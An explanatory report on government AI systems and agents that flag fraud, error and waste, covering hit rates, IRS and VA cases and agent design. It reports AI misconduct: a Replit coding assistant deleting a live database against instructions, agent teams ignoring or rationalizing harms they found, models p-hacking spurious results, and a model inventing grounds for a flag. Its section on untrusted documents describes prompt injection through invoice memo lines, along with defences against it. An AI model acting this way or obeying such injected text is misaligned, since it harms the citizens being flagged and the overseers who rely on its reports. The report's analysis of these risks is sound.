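# Government use of AI agents to detect fraud, error and waste: wrong flags, official deference and legal responsibility

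## What risk-detection agents are and why governments use them

Governments pay more invoices, benefits and refunds than their staff can check individually, so tax agencies, benefit offices, procurement departments and public audit institutions use software to pick out the payments, contracts, claims and returns that deserve a closer look. Most of that software applies written rules or computes a risk score. In 2025 and 2026, some public bodies also began to try AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction, using tools such as database queries. A risk-detection agent searches public records for signs of fraud, error or waste, or gathers evidence after another system has found such a sign.

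### One supplier, two payments

Suppose a city pays a cleaning firm $8,400 in early March. The firm's bookkeeper doesn't notice the payment and emails the invoice again. A clerk enters it as new, and the city pays a second time. If a system marks the second payment for attention, it has produced a *flag*, a signal that the case may involve fraud, error or waste. A flag is a reason to check the case, not a finding that something is wrong. If the firm had cleaned two buildings at the same price and sent an invoice for each, the second payment would be correct and the flag would be a *wrong flag*, or false positive. A real duplicate that the system doesn't flag is a *missed case*, or false negative.

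Suppose the city makes 10,000 payments a year and 50 of them are duplicates. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that really are irregular, is 0.5%. The system flags 100 payments, and 40 of those are duplicates.

| | Duplicate | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The *hit rate*, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged cases that prove irregular. Here it is 40%. The city finds most of its duplicates, but it also queries or delays 60 payments that were in order. Because the system is right about 9,930 payments out of 10,000, its seller could truthfully advertise it as 99.3% accurate. Buyers and auditors should instead ask for the hit rate and the number of missed cases.

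*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. If the city freezes the cleaning firm's next payment because of a wrong flag, someone has to be able to tell the firm why and answer for the decision before a court, an auditor or the city council. That might be the official who reviewed the flag and acted on it, the agency that deployed the system, or the vendor that supplied it. The software can produce an explanation, but it cannot be accountable because nobody can impose consequences on it.

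### Four kinds of system

A *data match* compares two sets of records and lists where they disagree. Here it would compare the city's payments with its register of invoices and list any invoice paid twice. That works if the clerk reused the invoice number. If the clerk typed 2026/118 where the first entry read 2026-118, the register holds two invoices for two payments, and the match misses the duplicate.

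A *scoring model* is a statistical model that gives each payment a number for its estimated risk and does nothing further. Its builders train it on past payments that auditors have marked as duplicates or as sound. The second March payment might score 0.87 because its supplier, amount and timing resemble those of earlier duplicates. The official who receives the score has to work out what, if anything, is wrong.

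A *language-model script* is a fixed program that calls a language model. The programmer sets the steps in advance. For example, the script might take each pair of payments to the same supplier, send the text of both invoices to the model, ask whether they bill for the same work, and write the answer in a column. The stray slash no longer matters, because the model can process free text, but the script still follows the same steps for every pair and then stops.

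An *AI agent* gets an assignment, such as finding the first quarter's duplicate payments and preparing a case file on each (the summary, evidence and reasoning that an official will use). It queries the ledger, opens both invoices for a suspected duplicate, and chooses its next step based on what they contain. It might search the mailbox for a reminder from the bookkeeper, check whether the firm has refunded the money, and draft a letter. This resembles the work of a junior auditor. It also makes mistakes harder to locate, because a case file can look complete even if the agent never opened the system that recorded the refund.

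These categories nearly match those in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), except that the paper divides scoring models by whether experts can inspect the learned logic. It argues that oversight of agents has to shift from judging single outputs afterwards to monitoring the process while it runs, and that no current evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks. Its review of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government found that 31% motivated the work with one kind of system and then studied another, and that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system supported. The same mistake is easy to make with wrong flags, because most of the hard evidence comes from data matches and scoring models rather than agents.

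### Fraud, error, waste and improper payments

The second payment to the cleaning firm is an improper payment, regardless of intent. US law defines an improper payment as any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and it expressly includes duplicates. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, distinguishes this from fraud, which means obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation. If the clerk and the bookkeeper both made honest mistakes, the payment is an error. If the firm sent the second copy knowing that the city had already paid, it may be fraud, but only a court or another adjudicator can decide that. The payment records could be identical in both cases, so a system that searches only those records cannot distinguish error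 from fraud.

Waste differs from fraud and error. If the city pays the correct price, once, for cleaning a building it emptied last year, the payment may be entirely lawful and still buy nothing useful.

Official totals mix several of these things. According to GAO's *Improper Payments* (2026), federal agencies estimated $186 billion of improper payments in fiscal 2025, divided into four categories, none of which measures fraud. Overpayments made up 82% of the total. Another 8% were payments that agencies could not classify for lack of documents, 5% were underpayments, and 5% were "technically improper", meaning that the right recipient was paid the right amount but the payment broke a procedural rule.

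A flagged sum is even further from a proven loss, because it counts every suspected case at full value, including wrong flags. The best-documented example is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which uses 76 sets of selection criteria to hold back returns that may involve identity theft before it pays a refund. These filters are not an agent. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the filters selected about 7.5 million returns claiming $82.1 billion in refunds in 2024 and 2025, up to November. The IRS had confirmed identity theft in 329,000 of them and counted $7.0 billion as protected, or 8.5% of the flagged sum. Some reviews were still open, so that share may rise, but it cannot come close to 100%, because 2.4 million of the 4.4 million returns selected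 in 2024 were legitimate. The $7.0 billion is not a loss either, because the IRS stopped those refunds.

Data matches need the same caution. Thomas testified that GAO compared recipients of a health insurance tax credit with death records and found more than 58,000 dead people among the recipients. In 7,000 instances, the recorded date of death came before enrollment, which is hard to explain innocently unless the date is wrong. The others were presumably alive when they enrolled, and a match alone cannot show whether someone deceived the government or an insurer was slow to close the account.

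### What governments were running in 2025 and 2026

The clearest example of an actual agent is in an IRS pilot. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports how Jim Clifford, an IRS director, described it on November 13. Older machine-learning models flag the returns, the agent reads the taxpayer's reply and builds the case, and an employee decides, so the agent itself does not detect anything. Clifford had no date for deployment, and Bracken gives no error figures for the agent. Clifford did say that the IRS is "99% accurate" in thwarting attempted identity theft refund fraud. Taken literally, that figure measures the fraud the agency stops and does not cover the legitimate returns it holds.

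The inspector general has published that information for the filters, at least. Legitimate returns made up 59% of selections on average from 2018 to 2022, 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The 2.4 million legitimate returns held in 2024 were only 1.4% of all returns filed. Both measures are correct, but an agency will prefer to quote the second. One change to the filters shows how selecting more suspect returns can also hold up more legitimate ones. In 2024 the IRS began selecting more returns with a certain feature, which is redacted in the published audit. The number selected rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. These figures imply that the returns not found legitimate roughly doubled, from about 61,000 to about 131,000, while the legitimate returns selected rose from about 17,000 to about 131,000.

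The pilot is part of a much larger program. GAO (2026) reported in March that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of the 126, 61% were still in development.

Turkey's finance ministry has an AI-supported accounting project in full operation. In August 2026 the state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported that the project had identified more than 2 billion lira of public spending "at risk of inefficiency". The project runs inside the accounting platform of 497 public administrations, which handles some 150 million accounting records and 18 million payment orders a year. The report describes risk analysis and detection of faulty spending, but nothing that would make the system an agent. The 2 billion lira is only the amount flagged, and the report doesn't give a hit rate, the number of wrong flags or the amount recovered. "Inefficiency" is also closer to waste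 than to fraud or error, and officials can disagree at length about what counts as waste.

Bulgaria's system is at an earlier stage. The Bulgarian National Audit Office's *The BNAO Introduces Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement Audits* presents ODIS, an assistant that the research institute INSAIT at Sofia University built for the office's auditors. ODIS uses public procurement data to help them check whether tenders were lawful. At the launch in November 2025, the office's president said ODIS was "still in the training phase". The office calls it an "intelligent AI assistant", which could mean that it plans its own steps or that it answers questions one at a time. The office gave no error figures.

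These cases fit the wider pattern among audit institutions. For *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) consulted 15 institutions across 14 countries and the European Union. They found adoption at an early stage, with a gap between pilots and operational use at scale. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* reports from the same paper that 87% of the institutions (13 of 15) had at least one AI tool in production. A single tool for translating or summarizing documents is enough to count, so the figure doesn't show how many institutions use AI to flag payments.

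True AI agents are still rare. The Swiss Federal Audit Office is one of the few public auditors to have described early experience with them, in *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026). Most of the other systems listed in the OECD's *AI in Government* are either older kinds of system, such as a machine-learning tool that Lithuanian investigators use to rank cases involving EU funds, or language-model assistants, such as ChatTCU, which retrieves case information for Brazil's federal auditors.

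### The case for using them

The first government-wide estimate, from GAO, put annual federal fraud losses at $233 billion to $521 billion, based on data for 2018 to 2022. *U.S. GAO's Fraud Estimates* (Donovan, Dunahoo and colleagues, 2026) equates this with 3 to 7% of federal spending. The improper payment figures averaged about $212 billion a year over the same period, less than the bottom of the fraud range, so the fraud estimate is not a subset of those figures. The two estimates use different methods, and agencies leave some programs out of their improper payment totals.

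Estimates from other countries have similarly wide ranges. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) cites a British Cabinet Office review that put fraud and related loss at £31 billion to £48 billion a year, and a National Audit Office estimate of £55 billion to £81 billion for fraud and error in 2023–24. Australian federal bodies reported about A$105 million of external fraud in 2023–24, while the estimated loss to fraud is A$5 billion to A$25 billion a year. Even if that estimate is several times too high, existing checks find very little of the fraud.

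Manual sampling will not close that gap. If the city's auditors draw 200 of the 10,000 payments at random, they can expect to find one duplicate. The sample gives them a rough idea of the size of the problem but leaves the other 49 duplicates undetected. Checking every payment by hand is impractical at national scale, because one minute on each of Turkey's 18 million annual payment orders would occupy about 170 people full time. Software can examine every transaction before the money is paid out. The OECD considers this cheaper than "pay-and-chase", the practice of paying first and trying to recover the money later.

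The argument so far supports automated checking, which simple tools can do. Thomas testified that the US Small Business Administration used a rules-based tool, without AI, to find $4.7 billion in pandemic loans that went to ineligible recipients or unauthorized uses. The argument for agents is that they could also help with the work that follows a flag. The IRS sent 3.7 million authentication notices in 2024 and needs staff to check the answers, but it cut its staff heavily in 2025. If an agent can read a taxpayer's letter on the day it arrives, an honest taxpayer might get a refund weeks sooner. Missed cases also hurt individuals. The IRS says it takes about 18 months to resolve the case of a person whose identity a thief has used to file a return.

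That case is strong but mostly a forecast. The OECD names the lack of robust impact measurement as a key obstacle to wider use of AI by integrity bodies, and nobody has yet published figures showing that an agent shortens these waits without adding errors of its own.

### The objection about priorities

Some critics question what governments use AI for, even if the systems work. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), from the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, argues that a significant share of government AI serves to catch fraud and noncompliance and too little of it helps people obtain what they are due. Eligible Americans leave more than $140 billion in federal benefits unclaimed each year, partly because the paperwork is too difficult. Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in 2025, about twice the previous year's number. The center's counter-example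 is Wisconsin, where the licensing department used AI to cut waiting times for nurses, contractors and others. The state issued 35% more licenses in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, worth an estimated $54 million in additional wages.

The center does not establish how large the policing share is. It reports that about half of recent federal uses fall under "mission-enabling", but that category includes human resources and facilities management. An agency can also pursue both aims. The $10 billion of underpayments in GAO's figures is in the same records as the overpayments, and a system that can find one can usually look for the other, so searching only for overpayments is the agency's choice. The center's strongest argument is about measurement. It considers a system a failure if it catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people, however good the fraud numbers look.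 If an agency publishes only the amount of money flagged, outsiders cannot see whether this has happened.

### Where accountability can fail

Accountability can fail at the flag, at the official's response to it, or at the remedy. It fails at the flag when nobody can explain why the system flagged the cleaning firm or say how often its flags are wrong. The public cannot do either for the Turkish system.

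How an official responds to a flag is a separate risk, because a good flag can still lead to a bad decision. Clifford told Bracken that humans would always make the judgments at the IRS, and the Bulgarian National Audit Office quotes the country's prime minister as saying that auditors will continue to supervise such technologies. These assurances offer little protection if the reviewing official approves whatever the case file recommends, and an official who dismisses sound flags also does damage.

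The remedy can fail even when the rest of the process works reasonably well. The inspector general found that the IRS posted returns within 13 days on average once taxpayers had proved their identity, but did not examine how long it took them to prove it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office inside the IRS, reported that filters of all kinds froze more than 14 million individual returns in the 2026 filing season, and that some people waited weeks or months for refunds they needed for rent, groceries or medical bills. Most people prove their identity online. The IRS answered 19% of the about 2.4 million calls to its line for returns frozen over suspected identity theft, according to a Columbia Gorge News report on the same findings.

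## How an agent gets from records to a flag

In *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026), two auditors at the Swiss Federal Audit Office, describe a design for an audit agent in enough detail to trace a flag back to its origins. In their example, an auditor might ask the agent to identify suspicious journal entries in the third quarter of 2025. A journal entry is the basic record of a transaction in a set of accounts. It holds a date, an amount, the accounts debited and credited, the user who posted it and usually a line of free text.

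### One instruction, step by step

The agent's language model first breaks the instruction into smaller tasks and picks a tool for each from a list that the audit team has approved. The tools are ordinary programs with narrow jobs, such as pulling entries out of the accounting system. Auditors have used programs like these since about the 1960s, but a person had to choose, set up and run each one. In the Swiss design, the agent does this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that gives every tool the same kind of interface without changing the tool itself.

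An extraction tool then returns 15,420 entries. An anomaly detection tool marks 127 as unusual, and a risk assessment tool ranks those by size and risk indicators and labels 23 as high-risk. The agent writes up the 23 as case files with explanations and charts, and an auditor decides what to do about them. These figures are illustrative, not measured results, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 23 would prove irregular.

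| Step | Result in the example | How an irregular entry can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A list of tasks and tools | The plan leaves out a ledger |
| Extraction | 15,420 entries | A wrong date filter excludes it |
| Anomaly detection | 127 anomalies | It looks ordinary next to the others |
| Ranking | 23 high-risk entries | A small amount puts it among the other 104 |
| Case file | 23 write-ups | The write-up omits the fact that makes it suspicious |

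The auditor reads about one entry in 670, so most of the selection happens before a person sees any entries. Two of these steps take little work to check. Comparing the extracted total with the ledger's total for the quarter shows whether entries are missing, and reading a random sample of the 104 lower-ranked anomalies shows whether the ranking discards too much.

In this design, a conventional detector judges the 15,420 entries, not the language model. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative, in which a script shows a language model each entry and asks whether it is anomalous. The test used about 5,000 real, anonymized entries. One small model, Gemma-7B, produced 32 wrong flags when its prompt included a conventional detector's verdict, and 1,973 when it didn't. (The counts for the run without the verdict add up to 5,300 entries, so the 1,973 may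 be a little off.) Two other models produced somewhat fewer wrong flags without the verdict, so the test is not strong evidence for the Swiss arrangement. The labels came from auditors' rule-based tests, so a "wrong" flag here is one that disagrees with the rules. The safest reading is that results depend heavily on the combination of model and detector, and that an agency has to test the one it intends to use.

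### When older models raise the flag

The IRS pilot uses the language model at a different stage. The older models flag a return, the IRS compares it with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud, and the agent starts work only after the taxpayer has replied. Clifford, the IRS director, told Bracken that the agent should "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and hand over to an employee when a decision is needed. He called this clerical, rote work.

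That description understates the agent's influence. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent compiling evidence has to make "discretionary micro-decisions" about which information to include and how to present it. Suppose a taxpayer sends eleven pages, one of which explains that she moved in May and her employer still had the old address. If the agent reports the mismatched address but leaves out the explanation, the employee still makes the decision, but from a file in which the mismatch looks suspicious.

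The taxpayer's reply is also the best chance to discover a wrong flag. About half of the returns the identity theft filters held in 2024 were legitimate. If the pilot covers returns like those, many of the letters the agent reads will come from people who did nothing wrong, and anything its summary omits will tend to be evidence in their favor. The employee should see the original pages next to the summary, with a list of any pages the summary doesn't use.

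### What the agent may do, and in what order

An agency has to decide whether the agent can only read records or can also act, for example by holding a payment, sending a letter or closing a case. Letting the agent act saves time, and the argument for it is strongest where a mistake is easy to undo, as with a standard request for a missing page.

The argument for read-only access is that agents don't always follow instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. It could not have done so with read-only access. The paper keeps such violations out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average.

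Willig and Schreyer recommend giving the agent only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege, and extending that access in stages. The agent might start with a single document search, then get tools that extract data or apply control rules, and only later run whole chains of tools. For fraud work, a reasonable default is that the agent reads records and drafts letters, and an official sends the letters.

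The designer also decides whether to fix the sequence of steps or let the agent choose it. A fixed sequence, as in a language-model script, applies the same checks to each case, which makes it easier to demonstrate equal treatment and locate errors. An agent that chooses its own steps can follow a lead. For example, a fixed sequence that never queries the refund records would flag the city's duplicate payment to the cleaning firm even though the firm had already repaid it. But Rabanser and colleagues warn that when an agent's sequence of actions varies, its compliance is harder to audit and it fails in different ways.

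A compromise is to require certain checks and then let the agent investigate freely. An ordinary program, rather than the language model, can block any flag until every required check has run.

### Whether a second run gives the same answer

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent might flag a supplier on Monday and clear it on Tuesday using the same records. For a public body, this inconsistency is a fairness problem as well as a technical one.

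Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome, 0.64 if nine runs in ten succeed, and 0 if half succeed. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. An agency could apply the same formula to flags by letting *p* be the share of runs that flag the case. Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, the researchers found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more.

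Newer models are more accurate but still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their calculated chance of getting a whole group right, with four tries at each variant and no mistakes, averaged 85.8%.

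Running the agent twice and sending any disagreement to a person would catch only some of the errors. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and two wrong runs can easily agree. A second model from another company is also a weaker check than it seems, because different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

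Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and arithmetic. An agent can make these mistakes when it reads a photographed receipt or a scanned table, but it avoids them when it gets an amount by querying the ledger.

The percentages don't carry over to audit work. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, used many computer-generated images, and gave the models one turn and no tools. An audit agent can query a database and recheck its work, which should help. But it also takes many more steps, and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

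Tests closer to auditing exist, but they are older. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,102 tasks built from real company filings and averaging more than 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). *FinVerBench* (2026), a later benchmark for checking financial statements, reports that accuracy on *FinAuditing* fell by 60% to 90% when the information was spread over a hierarchy of documents. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

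Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for government work, which include realistic public-sector tasks with linked steps, and figures for cost and fairness. An agency will have to measure an agent's consistency on its own records, for instance by running the agent several times on a hundred old cases and counting how often the flag changes.

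### One agent or several

The Swiss example uses one agent with several tools. A larger system might use one agent to extract entries, another to test them and a third to write the case files. Dividing the work can be faster, and it lets one agent check another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on 12 tasks. Teams could get more done, but they followed the ethical standards of their training less well than a single agent.

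Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. A team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, tended to miss more cases to stay within budget than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

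On another task, building a news recommender without too much misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on the next.

Diffusion of responsibility is the best-supported explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered the harm less often. When they did discover it, they more often ignored it, rationalized it or left it to another agent. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

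Making the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable overall. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to fix any part of it.

None of the tasks was audit work, all the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost that may not arise in a search for odd journal entries. The same problem could still occur in a team of audit agents. If one agent extracts the 15,420 entries and another looks for anomalies, each can do its job correctly while neither checks that the entries cover the whole quarter. An agency that uses several agents should make one of them responsible for the complete result, and should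 not count a reviewing agent as a safeguard until tests show that it catches errors. For a job as small as the Swiss example, a single agent is simpler.

### Source links, logs and untrusted documents

Every factual claim in a case file should link to the record that supports it, down to the ledger entry or the page. An official can then check a claim in seconds, and an ordinary program can confirm that a quoted amount appears in the place cited. Links help most when the agent has invented an amount, because there is no source to link to. They help less when the agent cites a real number but misinterprets it, and they don't reveal evidence the agent left out.

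A log of tool calls reveals omissions because it records each query, when the agent made it and what came back. If the log has no query to the refund records, the agent never looked for a refund. Willig and Schreyer connect both features to the International Standards on Auditing, which require reliable evidence and enough documentation for an experienced auditor to understand what was done and on what basis. The agent's own explanation can't replace the log, because Kadir and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, even if auditors find it useful. Somebody independent still has to inspect the log.

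The last design choice is how the agent handles documents from outside. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can treat evidence as instructions. A supplier could write in an invoice's memo line that the finance office has already verified the payment and that it needs no further review. This is called prompt injection, and Kadir and colleagues list free-text fields as a route for it. The risk is greater in fraud detection than in most office work because the person under suspicion often writes the document.

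Telling the model to ignore such text helps only when the model complies. A stronger safeguard is to give the component that reads outside documents no tools and let it return only a few fixed fields, such as an amount, a date and an invoice number. A false amount can still get through, so the agent should check each amount against the agency's own records.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

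In March 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language-model script, not an agent, to look for contracts to cancel. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, finished a first version of the script on his second day. In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia writes that it was designed to extract the text of the contract files, have a language model flag candidates for cancellation, and list those in a spreadsheet for review. He puts the number of active contracts at over 90,000, while the VA's figure was 76,000.

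ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published its analysis in June 2025. The script had flagged more than 2,000 contracts and made several kinds of errors.

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. ProPublica notes that OpenAI's models could take inputs more than 50 times as long. A log of how much of each document the model received would have exposed the problem. An agent that could choose its own steps could have fetched the remaining pages.

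**Wrong amounts.** The script prompted the model to find each contract's total value in the text. The model returned $34 million for about 1,100 contracts, some of which were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were in USASpending, a public database, so an approved tool could have looked them up by contract number instead of having the model extract them. A link to the source would have let a reviewer spot the wrong number. Even adding up these values would have raised doubts, because they come to more than $37 billion.

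An agent can invent the basis for a flag. For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field, then recommended cancellation as if the contract covered administrative support. It actually covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Requiring a source link for every claim would have stopped this flag, because the model had no evidence to link to.

The model was instructed to spare direct patient care, but the prompt didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what makes a consultant necessary. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patients. It flagged more than 500 contracts on the ground that VA staff could easily do the work, without any data on whether the VA had the staff. Contracting experts can catch this problem at the planning step by approving written definitions and striking out questions that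 none of the approved tools can answer. Links and logs would not have caught it. A more capable agent would have read more pages and then applied the same vague terms, probably with a more convincing case file.

The clarifications added to the prompt in response to earlier errors all dealt with contracts that the model had failed to flag. Testing the model on contracts that the VA knew it needed would have revealed wrong flags.

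The script also read documents that contractors had helped to write. There is no evidence that anyone tried to manipulate it, but contractors had a clear incentive to. After Lavingia published the code, contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them.

Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes but said he knew others would vet the list, and that no contract ended "without human review". He told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. He also said VA staff later corrected the wrong amounts. The VA said its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times.

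The defense has some force, because the script could only read, so no error in it could cancel a contract directly. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. But the VA canceled nearly 600 contracts in all, and outsiders cannot tell which of those cancellations the list influenced. Under this defense, the reviewers are also the only safeguard, and they received a spreadsheet with the flagged contracts at the top. Conditions for review were already poor before Lavingia arrived. When DOGE picked out contracts earlier that year, one VA employee had only a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited such justifications to 255 characters.

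## Estimating and testing how many flags will be wrong

Before acting on any flags, an agency can estimate how many will be wrong. The calculation needs only three numbers and is the same for a data match, a scoring model or an AI agent.

### The hit-rate formula

Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of irregular cases that the system flags, which statisticians call recall), and *w* the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. Then:

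hit rate = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

If 1% of 1,000,000 payments are irregular, a system that catches 90% of those 10,000 payments produces 9,000 correct flags. If it also flags 5% of the 990,000 sound payments, it produces 49,500 wrong flags. Of the 58,500 flags in total, 9,000 are correct, a hit rate of 15.4%, and the other 84.6% are wrong.

| Version of the example | Right flags | Wrong flags | Hit rate |
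|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| System catches every irregular payment | 10,000 | 49,500 | 16.8% |
| System flags 0.5% of sound payments | 9,000 | 4,950 | 64.5% |
| Base rate is 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

Catching every irregular payment would barely raise the share of flags that are right, because sound payments outnumber irregular ones 99 to 1 and produce most of the flags. Cutting *w* from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share a great deal. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, *c* has to be 99 times *w*, so a system that catches 90% of irregular payments can flag only about 0.9% of sound ones.

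The base rate is often the hardest of the three numbers to get. It has to count cases, not money, and only cases of the particular irregularity that the system looks for. Thomas testified that the dead people in GAO's health insurance match were about 0.4% of all recipients of the tax credit in 2023, and those recorded as dead before they enrolled were only about 0.05%. If a system with the error rates of the first example searched for those enrollments, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be right.

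### Reading a test result

Suppose a vendor tests the same system on 1,000 irregular payments and 1,000 sound ones. It flags 900 of the irregular payments and 50 of the sound ones. The vendor correctly reports a hit rate of 94.7% (900 of 950 flags), but the base rate in the test was 50%. An agency should take *c* and *w* from the test and put its own base rate into the formula.

Published tables can also mislead. Kadir and colleagues ran their detectors on a synthetic ledger of 5,000 entries with 50 anomalies. Standard rule-based tests found all 50 but also flagged 942 sound entries, a hit rate of 5%. A conventional anomaly detector found all 50 with 169 wrong flags, a hit rate of 23%. A script using Gemma 2B, a small language model, found 49 with 685 wrong flags, a hit rate of 7%. But the paper's table lists precision of 0.53, 0.61 and 0.53. Those values match the average of two precisions,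 one for flagged entries and one for unflagged entries. When 99% of entries are sound, the precision for unflagged entries is close to 1 for almost any system. A buyer who took the 0.53 for the rule-based tests as their hit rate would expect about half the flags to be right, when only one in twenty was. It is safer to ask for the counts of right flags, wrong flags, missed anomalies and correctly unflagged entries, and to calculate the hit rate from them.

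A small test can produce no wrong flags by luck. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, reports that one detector wrongly flagged none of 80 legitimate samples. It gives the error rate as "at most 3.8%" instead of zero, using the rule of three. Under this rule, after *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit would allow about 37,000 wrong flags on 990,000 sound payments. Showing that *w* is below 0.5% takes about 600 sound cases with no wrong flags, and those cases have to resemble the ones the system will handle in use.

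### When an agent runs many checks

A simple data match makes one comparison, but an agent with access to a ledger, a company register and a mailbox can run twenty checks on a supplier and report any that fail. If each check wrongly fails 1% of sound cases and the checks are independent, a sound case passes all twenty with probability 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so the agent flags 18.2% of sound cases. In the million-payment example, that is about 180,000 wrong flags, and the hit rate would be only about 5% even if the agent caught every irregular payment.

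Scientists have the same problem when they try one analysis after another until something looks significant. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes how a series of defensible choices, such as which records to exclude and when to stop looking, can raise the real error rate above the stated one. Language models make this searching easier. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run, inspect and revise a language-model analysis immediately and repeatedly, which also defeats the usual safeguard of registering a plan before the data exist.

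*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured how often language models report false effects when they can search for an analysis. The researchers removed the treatment effect from a set of experiments, so that any significant result was false, and gave eleven models ten rounds to search. The models reported an effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, compared with an expected rate of 5%. When the models had to choose each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

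These were statistical experiments, not fraud searches, but the same remedy applies. The agency writes down the checks, and what counts as failing each one, before the agent opens the quarter's records. The agent can still explore, but anything it finds that way is a lead, which somebody has to confirm with evidence the agent did not use to find it. The case file should also list the checks that the supplier passed, because one failure in twenty checks is weaker evidence than one failure in a single check.

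Real checks are rarely independent. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would produce at least one false result 40% of the time. In the experiment above, picking the most significant of ten analyses gave a false result only 8.8% to 12.1% of the time, presumably because the analyses were variations on one another. Twenty checks that each wrongly flag 1% of sound cases can together flag anywhere from 1% of them, if the same cases fail every check, to 20%, if no case fails more than one.

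Overlap between checks therefore reduces the number of people wrongly flagged, but it makes each wrong flag look better supported. Among 1,000 sound suppliers, twenty such checks produce 200 wrong failures on average, however much the checks overlap. If the checks are independent, those failures fall on about 182 suppliers, mostly one each. If they all depend on the same out-of-date address, the failures fall on 10 suppliers, who each fail all twenty checks, so the evidence against them looks overwhelming to an official who opens their files.

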